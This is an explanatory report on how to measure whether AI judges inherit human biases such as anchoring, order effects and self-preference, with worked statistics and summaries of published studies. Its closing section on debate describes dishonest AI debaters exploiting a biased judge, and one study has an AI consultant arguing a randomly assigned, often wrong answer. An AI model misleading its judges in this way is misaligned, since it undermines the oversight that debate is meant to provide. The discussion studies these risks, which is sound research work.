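The test questions must be new to the model. Tversky and Kahneman's question about African nations has appeared in textbooks for decades, and a model trained on them may repeat the biased answer or the warning against it. Car listings written after the model's training ended and newly generated gambles avoid this problem.

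Researchers then have to measure the human bias on these new questions, because the effect may be larger or smaller than in the old study. A pilot study can help them find cars that people consider borderline, since the price can hardly raise the rating of a car that everyone already rates "high". But if researchers keep the cars on which the price swayed pilot raters most, they must measure the bias again with different people, because part of the effect in the pilot was luck.

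Next, for each rater, a coin toss assigns each car a high or low price. A third group that sees no price would show whether the high price pulls ratings up, the low price pulls them down, or both. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a neutral comparison of this kind. One version of a question asks how much to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether the reader intends to allocate more than 74%.

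People and models should read the same listing, word for word, and choose between the same two answers. If mechanics look under the bonnet while a model only reads a paragraph, any difference in their verdicts may come from what the mechanics saw. Each person should rate a given car only once, since they would remember it. A model can rate the car at both prices if each rating starts in a fresh session.

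The test should also include changes that people ignore. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, made some changes to survey questions that shift people's answers, such as reversing the order of the options, and others that do not, such as adding typos. All nine models they tested, which are now old, reacted significantly to some of the changes that people ignore. If typos in a car listing move a judge's verdict as much as the price does, the judge is unstable, and its reaction to the price is poor evidence of a human-like bias.

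Researchers testing AI models for anchoring can find almost any result, depending on the set-up they choose. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested nine models in a total of 2,430 defensible set-ups, varying the instructions, the question, the anchor's distance, the way the anchor appeared and the handling of outliers. On the index used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, the reverse of anchoring, to above 1.

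Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to publish their hypotheses, exact prompts, model versions and planned analysis before collecting data, and to disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. For the value test, they should also decide in advance what to do when a judge refuses to choose between "high" and "low".

### Changing only the labels

Suppose the test finds that people's and an AI judge's valuations both lean towards the asking price. The judge may have learned this bias from human raters' labels or from text by people who anchor, or any number in a prompt may affect its answer. To find out whether the labels are responsible, researchers have to train models on different labels and keep everything else the same.

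The easiest way to build the training sets is to keep every human verdict and vary the price shown beside it. Each training example consists of a car, a price and a verdict. The biased set uses the price the rater saw. For the corrected set, the researchers choose each price by a new coin toss, so that it is no longer linked to the verdict. For the reversed set, they swap the high and low prices.

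In the earlier example, people wrongly rated low-value cars "high" 60% of the time at the high price and 20% at the low one. In the corrected set, the figure is 40% at both prices, and in the reversed set it is 20% at the high price and 60% at the low one. All three sets contain the same cars and the same verdicts, so the corrected set still contains the raters' mistakes.

Researchers then train a copy of the same model on each set and have each copy rate new cars. If the labels cause the bias, the first copy's ratings should lean towards the high price, the second's should not depend on the price, and the third's should lean in the opposite direction from the first's.

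Glickman and Sharot made part of this comparison in their experiment with faces. Their network's 15-point bias towards "sad" shrank to 1 point when they replaced people's answers with accurate labels for the same images. Only the labels differed, so they must have caused the change. But people's answers were also much noisier, since they were right only 63% of the time. Training the network on similarly noisy labels that leaned towards "happy" would have shown whether noise brings out a tendency in the network itself to answer "sad".

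Two training runs on identical labels can also produce different models, because chance affects the order of the examples and some of the starting weights. Itzhak and colleagues accounted for this when they studied whether biases come from a model's original training on text or from the later examples that teach it to follow instructions. They took two models, trained each on the other's examples, and ran the training three times for each version. Across 32 biases, the pattern of bias depended mostly on the original model.

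Changing the labels in the value test shows only what a model inherits from labels. If all three copies lean towards the high price by the same amount, they may have learned to do so from human writing. To prove it, researchers would have to change the training text and repeat the original training, which Itzhak and colleagues consider too expensive to be realistic.

### Calculating the two biases

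The calculation uses the share of "high" verdicts with and without the cue:

human bias = P(high | cue) − P(high | no cue), for people

model bias = P(high | cue) − P(high | no cue), for the AI judge

ratio = model bias ÷ human bias

For the cars, the cue is the high asking price. "No cue" can mean a listing with no price or, for a stronger contrast, one with the low price, provided that people and models get the same version. Here is an invented result using the low price:

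| Who judges | "High" at the high price | "High" at the low price | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| AI judge | 58% | 48% | 10 points |

The ratio is 0.5, so the AI judge has half the human bias. If each of the four percentages comes from 770 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.24 to 0.82. The judge is probably less biased than people, but its bias could be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths of theirs. When the human bias is only a few points, sampling error can make the ratio very large or even negative, so researchers should report both biases with the ratio.

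Percentage points can mislead when the judges start from different levels. If another judge goes from 90% to 97%, its bias is only 7 points, but its odds of answering "high" rise from 9 to about 32, a factor of 3.6. When people go from 45% to 65%, their bias is 20 points, but their odds rise by a factor of only 2.3. Measured by the change in odds, the judge is more biased than the people.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present a statistical framework that can work with log-odds. They developed it at the UK AI Security Institute to check automated graders, which is another name for LLM judges. It predicts each verdict from facts about the grader and about the item. For the results in the table, the formula would be:

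log-odds of "high" = −0.20 + 0.82 × price + 0.12 × AI − 0.42 × price × AI

Price is 1 if high and 0 if low, and AI is 1 for the AI judge and 0 for people. The 0.82 is the human bias. The 0.12 means the AI judge is slightly more generous than people when the price is low. The last term applies only when an AI judge sees a high price, so −0.42 is the AI judge's bias minus the human bias.

Researchers can add terms for cars that everybody likes, for individual raters who are lenient, and for cars on which people and the AI judge disagree. These terms help distinguish consistent disagreement from noise, which a single agreement score cannot do. Dubois and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. Their examples use simulated scores, which demonstrate the method but don't show how real judges behave. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges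 on trial* summarises the framework. According to that summary, the framework can also handle scores from 1 to 10 and counts of mistakes, so a value test doesn't have to reduce every answer to "high" or "low".

### A shifted threshold or poorer discrimination

When sale prices provide the correct answers, researchers can also test whether a cue changes how readily the judge answers "high" or makes the judge worse at telling good cars from bad ones. They can separate these effects with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception.

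The hit rate H is the share of high-value cars that the judge rates "high", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of low-value cars that it rates "high". The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The two measures are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the judge needs less evidence to answer "high". In this invented case, the price changes only the criterion:

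| Asking price | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| High | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Suppose that a distracting detail in the listing lowers the hit rate from 70% to 60% and raises the false-alarm rate from 30% to 40%. Sensitivity falls from about 1.0 to 0.5. But if half the cars are high-value, the judge still answers "high" 50% of the time, so P(high | cue) − P(high | no cue) is zero and the simple test detects no effect.

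An AI judge might have the same criterion shift as people but much better sensitivity, which would make it more accurate even though it is equally biased. The calculation also works for debates if judges rate each claim as true or false instead of only naming a winner.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied these ideas to three language models in 168,000 trials. The study tested whether changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, would shift only the criterion, as changing the rewards does for a human participant. Temperature changed both the criterion and sensitivity, because it affects both the model's answer and its confidence in that answer. Researchers who compare judgments with and without a cue should therefore keep the temperature the same.

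### How many answers the test needs

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance, called 80% power, of detecting a real one. The number of independent answers needed in each group is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Researchers need about 385 answers with the cue and 385 without it to distinguish 60% "high" from 50%. To distinguish 55% from 50%, they need about 1,560 in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

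Comparing two biases takes more answers, because all four percentages contain sampling error. To detect a 10-point gap between the human bias and the model bias, researchers need about 770 answers in each of the four cells, or about 3,080 in total.

Showing that the two biases are the same is harder still. A test that finds no significant difference may have too few answers to detect one. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing in advance a range of differences too small to matter. They give ±0.18 log-odds, about 4.5 percentage points near 50%, as a common choice for this type of model. With 770 answers per cell, the 95% interval for the difference between the biases extends about 0.29 either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit inside this range. Even if the two measured biases were identical, researchers would need about 1,900 answers per cell to call them practically equal.

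The human half of the test could use 1,540 people who each rate one car. Asking one model about one car 1,540 times would not be equivalent, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains. Answers from fresh sessions may be independent draws from that model's range of possible answers, but the same weights and training history produced all of them. Asking repeatedly gives a precise estimate of how that model rates that car, but very little evidence about other cars or other models.

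Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares the mistake to having one volunteer read 40 sentences and counting the results as 40 volunteers. Suppose researchers ask a model about each of 77 cars ten times at a given price. If any two answers about the same car correlate at 0.5, the 770 answers give as much information about the average rating as 140 independent answers would (770 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). If the model always gives the same answer about the same car, they give only as much as 77 would. When the model rates every car at both prices, a car's general appeal cancels out of the comparison, but the price may still affect some cars' ratings more than others, so researchers need a good variety of cars.

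Ignoring such repetition can make the standard error much too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing model evaluations, cites work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times as large as those researchers usually report. If the reported standard error is a third of the correct one, 770 answers give only as much precision as about 86 independent answers.

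*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that models' answers hardly varied at lower temperatures, which exaggerated effect sizes. Researchers often calculate an effect size by dividing the shift in the average answer by the answers' standard deviation. If a cue shifts the average verdict by one point, the effect size is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 2, but 5 when it is 0.2.

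The number of cars, models and training runs the test needs depends on the claim. A developer testing one particular judge needs many cars. A claim about AI judges in general requires many models, and Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only. To show that biased labels produce biased judges, researchers need several training runs on each set of labels, and collecting more answers from a single run cannot make up for missing runs.

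### Interpreting the results

The experiment with three sets of labels is the clearest test of whether an AI judge inherits human bias. The table lists some possible results when the human bias is 20 points. A negative number means the model favours cars with the low price.

| Biased labels | Corrected labels | Reversed labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −20 | The model copies the bias in its labels |
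| 35 | 0 | −35 | The model amplifies the bias in its labels |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | The labels move a bias of 10 points that comes from elsewhere |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | The bias comes from elsewhere, and these labels do not change it |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The model has not learned to use the price |

A developer who buys a finished judge cannot run this experiment and has only the ratio to go on. A ratio near 1 is consistent with the judge having inherited human bias but does not prove it. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) warns that similar behaviour in people and models is not evidence of the same underlying process.

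Results for individual cars provide a better clue. If the price sways both people and the AI judge on old vans but not on nearly new hatchbacks, a coincidence is less likely. But old vans may be harder to value, which could make any judge rely more on the price. The origin of the bias may not matter much when choosing a final evaluator, since a judge with a ratio of 1 gives the same slanted verdicts wherever its bias came from.

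A ratio near zero is a good result only if the judge can use prices at all. Researchers can check this by telling the judge, in a separate run, that an independent expert set the price. If its verdicts then follow the price, the judge can use an informative price and ignore a random one, as it should. Researchers should also look at individual cars, because large shifts in opposite directions may average to zero. A negative ratio means that the judge values cars lower when the asking price is high, perhaps because it treats the price as an attempt to influence its verdict. This is also an error, because the price was chosen by a coin toss.

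These results apply only to the version of the judge that was tested. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and Lin cites research in which GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between March and June 2023. A developer who relies on a low ratio therefore has to record the exact version and repeat the test, with new cars, whenever the model changes.

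## What comparisons of human and AI judges have found

Researchers have tested AI judges for many of the biases that psychologists have found in people. Almost none of them changed the models' training data, so their results can show at most that a model errs in the same direction as people, not that it inherited the bias.

Many of the results also come from models released before 2025. They may not apply to newer models, because a bias can shrink or change form from one model generation to the next.

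### The order of the evidence

People tend to rate a defendant as more guilty when they hear the incriminating evidence last. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 do the same. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases that an earlier study had given to 120 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople. Each case had one part that pointed to guilt and another that pointed to innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. People and models rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half of the trials, they also gave an interim rating after the first part. The average final ratings were:

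| Who judges | Interim rating | Evidence of guilt first | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Averaged over both procedures, the order of the evidence moved people's ratings by 1.3 points, GPT-4o's by 1.5 and GPT-5.2's by 0.4. Model bias was therefore about 1.2 times human bias for GPT-4o (released in 2024) and about 0.3 times human bias for GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025).

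The interim rating widened the gap between the two orders for people and for both models, and Bessis and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of the increase. But it also raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders, by 0.70 points when the evidence of innocence came last and by 1.27 points when the evidence of guilt came last. People's final ratings fell by 0.54 points in the first case and rose by 0.39 points in the second. A developer who asks an AI judge for provisional scores partway through a long task might therefore raise the final score without meaning to.

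Changing the instructions did not reliably reduce the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but the same instruction made no clear difference to GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points.

People and models judged the same cases on the same scale, so this is fairly good evidence that the models' bias resembles the human one, although the models read English translations. It is not evidence that the models inherited the bias. Bessis and colleagues leave the cause open, but they suggest that models may give later statements more weight because later statements in ordinary writing often update earlier ones or draw the conclusion. If so, the models would have learned the bias from human text, but not from human verdicts about guilt.

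### An earlier score in the prompt

When an AI judge reviews several drafts of the same work, its prompt may include the previous draft's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether such a score pulls the new score toward it. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In another, it also described the text as a revision, numbered the attempt and gave an earlier score, drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

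These extra lines clearly lowered the average scores of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.27. Claude's pass rate dropped by 22 percentage points, although the texts had not changed. The average scores of the other five models, which date from 2024, fell by 0.01 to 0.25 points.

This differs somewhat from anchoring in people, whose estimates usually follow the number they have seen. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's score usually began with a 5 when the prompt had no extra lines and with a 4 when it had them, whether they gave the earlier score as 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, its score did follow the earlier one, rising 0.27 points for each additional point.

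Kapetanovic and colleagues had no human participants, so even the resemblance between human and AI judges depends on older experiments. They also did not tell the judges that the earlier scores were random, and a careful person might take a low score as a sign that a draft has problems. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the experiment could not show whether a high score would make verdicts more favorable.

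The same team then used real data from a company that checks whether messaging campaigns follow its rules. People had sorted 441 messages into three categories, and an older classifier had put 222 of them in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these mistakes when it did not see the classifier's wrong label and 11% when it did. On the other 219 messages, a wrong label in the prompt reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%.

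A warning to ignore earlier labels prevented this loss of accuracy on average. But on a scoring task, a similar warning did not reduce the drop in scores, and asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step made the drop larger. Developers can avoid the problem more simply by leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

### Favouring an option already chosen

People who have picked one of two options tend to remember it as better than it was. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues looked for this choice-supportive bias in older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*.

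In a memory test, 17 models chose between two options five times, with ten good and bad features listed for each option. The models then matched the features to the options. Most tended to attribute good features to the options they had chosen, as people do. The GPT models also tended to attribute bad features to their chosen options, unlike people. Larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones from the same family.

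The people in the original experiment had to rely on memory, while the models still had the feature lists in their prompts, so the same kind of error may have had different causes in people and models.

Zhuang and his co-authors also designed a test that did not depend on memory. A model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, and a model then interpreted the neutral ones. GPT-4o scored how favourable each interpretation was, from −5 to 5. All 19 models in this test interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably on average, while most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits neutrally or favourably. Adding the words "to you" to a prompt could greatly change the bias.

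Some of the models did better than 284 university-educated people on the same task. This comparison can show that the models resemble people, but it provides no evidence about where the models' bias came from. It also gives developers a reason to be careful with a judge that names a winner before scoring both answers, since the judge may choose its scores partly to justify its decision.

### The author's identity

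Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich (UZH) ran a version of the résumé experiment on AI judges, varying the stated author of a text. According to UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, four models wrote statements on 24 controversial topics and then judged them, sometimes with a made-up author attached. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, a Mistral model and Grok 2.

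When the prompt named no author, the four models' assessments agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. When it attributed the same text to a person from China, all four agreed with the text much less, including DeepSeek, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's agreement fell by up to 75% on topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty. Most of the models also agreed slightly less with a text when the prompt named another AI as its author.

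The experiment did not include human judges or change any training data, so it cannot show how closely the models resemble people or why they might. The models could plausibly have inherited the bias from human writing, since many people are prejudiced about nationality. UZH suggests that DeepSeek's judgments reflected an assumption that a Chinese person would hold a different view on Taiwan. If so, part of the effect came from a guess about the author, although the judge should have assessed only the text.

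### The letter B

AI judges sometimes have biases that psychologists would not have predicted. *Your LLM Judge may be biased* describes one in Llama 2, a 2023 model that is now outdated. When asked whether lines from film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive", the model classified all the positive lines correctly, but only 15% of the negative ones. People tend to favour positive answers and answers they have seen recently, though, and either tendency could explain this result.

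The researchers then swapped the labels, so that A meant positive and B meant negative. The model favoured "negative", which ruled out a preference for positive answers. It still favoured B when they printed option B above option A, which ruled out a preference for whichever option came last. When they replaced the letters with P and N, the model classified 75% of the positive lines and 96% of the negative ones correctly.

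The researchers knew of no human preference for the letter B. A commenter who used to tutor students for exams replied that test writers may have one. On a state maths test the commenter took in 2002, 38% of the correct answers were B. Llama 2 may have learned this pattern from exam papers. This is only an anecdote, but an AI judge could learn a bias from human text even if human judges don't have it.

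### Definitions from dictionaries and models

Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had four language models compare definitions from five English dictionaries with definitions the models had written. In 8,000 comparisons, the judges chose the first definition 65.7% of the time. Although authorship was hidden, they favoured their own definitions, in one case by 73.3 percentage points.

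The preference for the first position varies widely between AI judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 of them the same pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from that, GPT-5.4 was 8 and Qwen 3 8B was 19. Qwen also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so averaging repeated runs in the same order would not remove its bias.

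A model seems unlikely to learn to favour its own work directly from human verdicts, because human raters have no reason to prefer what that particular model writes. But it may learn to do so indirectly. If human ratings shaped both how a model writes and what it rewards, the model will tend to rate its own style highly. Piaget and colleagues used only models as judges, so their results cannot show whether people would have preferred the same definitions.

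### Refusals on ethical grounds

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) compared human and AI judges on 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Users of that website ask a question, read answers from two models and pick the better one or call a tie. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. Both models date from 2024, so the results describe older AI judges.

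Some answers were ethical refusals, in which the model declined to help because the request might be harmful. Others were technical refusals, in which the model declined because it lacked some ability or information, such as live news.

| Share of comparisons won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusals | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers | 36% | 46% | 50% |

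These percentages exaggerate the disagreement, because the AI judges called far fewer ties than users did, which gave every kind of answer more wins. Pasch also estimated how much a refusal changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for the answer's length and how closely it matched the question. By this measure, the AI judges were more lenient than users only towards ethical refusals, which reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. Technical refusals reduced it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

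Pasch suspects that safety training taught the models to value such refusals, but had no access to that training and could not confirm the cause. Paid raters rewarded an early Anthropic assistant for dodging sensitive questions, while Chatbot Arena's users had asked the questions themselves and presumably wanted answers. An AI judge that disagrees with those users may therefore have learned its preference from human raters. The disagreement also doesn't prove the AI judges wrong, since a user who wants help with something harmful is a poor judge of whether to refuse.

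### Correcting agreement for chance

Developers often validate an AI judge by counting how often its verdicts match people's. This percentage can be high even when the judge is poor. Suppose that people and an AI judge rate the same 100 research proposals:

| | Judge: "high" | Judge: "low" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: "high" | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| People: "low" | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

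They agree on 88 proposals. But two raters who each picked 10% of the proposals at random and called them "high" would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A judge that called every proposal "low" would agree with people 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0, and it would never find a good proposal. If people and the judge had each rated half the proposals "high", chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

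Norman and colleagues calculated both match rates and kappas for their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons that human experts had judged, the match rates ranged from 79% to 85%, but the kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one in three because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie).

That cannot be the whole explanation, because a match rate of 85% with chance agreement of one in three gives a kappa of 0.78. Norman and his co-authors left the comparisons that people called ties out of the match rate, but probably not out of kappa. Suppose people prefer A in 40 comparisons, prefer B in 40 and call 20 ties. A judge that never calls a tie and gets 34 of each 40 right has a match rate of 85% without the ties. With the ties included, it agrees with people in 68 of the 100 comparisons. If it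 picks A and B equally often, chance agreement is 40% and kappa is 0.47. Much of the gap may therefore arise because the judges didn't call ties when people did.

Kappa also depends on the kind of question. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, which mostly records preferences, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Narrow questions can produce high agreement too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI judges with a human consensus on seven criteria for replies to users who show signs of psychosis, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. The kappas were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.

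Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all labels are the same. If one rater gives 50 items the same label and another disagrees about one, the raters agree on 98% of the items, but kappa is 0. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore reports other measures for its deliberately lopsided test sets.

Like the match rate, kappa also counts mistakes that people and the judge share as agreement.

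### The value of research proposals

*TASTE*, a 2026 benchmark from Anthropic by Baig, Joren and Benton, comes closest to addressing whether something has a high or low value. It tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher considers better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to find attacks that existing tests miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared these verdicts with the scores of other researchers who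 had not been in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement.

The AI models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, a coin toss would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only the best model, Claude Fable 5, was arguably better than chance. Even that is uncertain, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. With chance agreement at 50%, the researchers' 77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, and Fable 5's 60% to a kappa of 0.20.

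Some of the models' errors came from a bias towards proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, even though people and models had both been instructed not to focus on this when scoring. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that closeness to the question had decided 42% of their verdicts, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, although only 18 pairs allowed this comparison. Training models to follow instructions may have caused this bias, but the study did not test that. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

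Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A developer who shows a general model human verdicts to make it more human-like might get a similarly superficial imitation.

TASTE did not measure the researchers' own biases, so it cannot show whether AI judges share those biases or inherited them. A model that agrees poorly with researchers can still have human biases. For example, it might be unable to tell which proposal they prefer, yet score a proposal higher because someone has attached a large sum to it.

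The human judgments used as the standard were also inconsistent. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among strongly confident verdicts given after discussion. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. More careful reading would not resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

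### Questions that divide people

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, studied what AI judges do when people have no agreed answer. They gathered about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept a question only if no more than 70% of people had given the same answer. The five models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all date from 2024 or earlier, so these results also describe past models.

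When the researchers asked a model directly for its view, it often chose "debatable" if that was an option. When another copy of the same model wrote a short case for each side and the model judged which was better, it took sides much more often, even though it could call a tie. The results were more mixed when a judge scored each case separately from 0 to 10. On some moral questions, it often gave both sides the same score because both were well argued.

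In moral dilemmas, the AI judges often favoured saving more lives, and on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, they tended to answer "no". Radharapu and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with people's answers on the moral, causal and linguistic questions. The more consistently a judge took one side, the less the distribution of its verdicts resembled that of people's answers.

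This differs from how people behave as a group, though an individual may take sides just as firmly. Taking sides firmly is not always a fault. Radharapu and colleagues point out that developers may want a firm answer to some questions that people or legal systems disagree on, such as whether drinking alcohol is allowed.

This matters more when the verdicts are used to train an AI system. Suppose 15 of 25 people answer "yes" to a moral dilemma and 10 answer "no". If one of these people, chosen at random each time, judged each attempt, a system that answered "no" would be rewarded 40% of the time. If a single AI judge always sides with "yes", the system is never rewarded for "no", and training will teach it to stop giving an answer that 40% of the people consider right.

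## Whether debate corrects or exploits a biased judge

Debate could correct a judge's bias or make it worse. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expected the result to depend on the judge. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust, the honest debater can win by pointing out the bias. If a judge accepts anything that supports a prejudice, debaters learn to make arguments that appeal to that prejudice. Irving and Askell therefore suggested that debate may remove biases when judging ability is above some threshold and magnify them when it is below.

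A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a 30% chance before the debate, or −0.85 in log-odds. In each round, the honest debater's argument raises the log-odds by 0.5 and the dishonest debater's lowers them by 0.3. After five rounds the judge is at +0.15, or 54%. A second judge starts with the same bias but is moved 0.5 by the dishonest arguments and 0.3 by the honest ones, and ends at −1.85, or 14%. A long enough debate would lead the first judge to the true answer from almost any starting point, and would mislead the second even from a neutral one.

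Irving and Askell called the threshold only an intuition. The range between good and bad judges could be wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. They did not know whether people are above the threshold.

The format of the debate matters too. In an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, a lay judge believed the liar despite being present throughout, because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next trial, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions during the debate, which fixed the problem.

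### Believers and sceptics judge claims about COVID-19

The most direct evidence on people with strong beliefs comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

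The judges assessed 121 claims on questions such as whether homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles. A judge first answered "true" or "false" and gave a confidence rating, then had three rounds of discussion with AI advisers and answered again. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned answer, so it was wrong about half the time. The advisers could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, while the judges saw only what the advisers told them. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind.

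| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

Both groups improved by about 7 points during debates. Debate's advantage over consultancy in the last column is three times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptics because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics somewhat better. When a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge gave it up in about 60% of sessions, compared with about 39% for sceptics. The sceptics' 4.7-point advantage from debate over consultancy could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

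The two groups were almost equally accurate before discussion, so the sceptics' beliefs did not make them much worse at judging these particular claims. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about correcting a serious bias than its recruitment suggests. The results broken down by confidence are better evidence. After debates, people corrected half of the wrong answers they had held with moderate confidence, but only a third of those they had held with strong confidence.

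The comparison with consultancy has another weakness. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a stronger group and had more practice. Their initial answers were only about 2 points more accurate, but they may have been much better at weighing arguments. The 7-point gain during debates does not depend on this comparison, although some of it might have come from thinking about the claim for another ten minutes.

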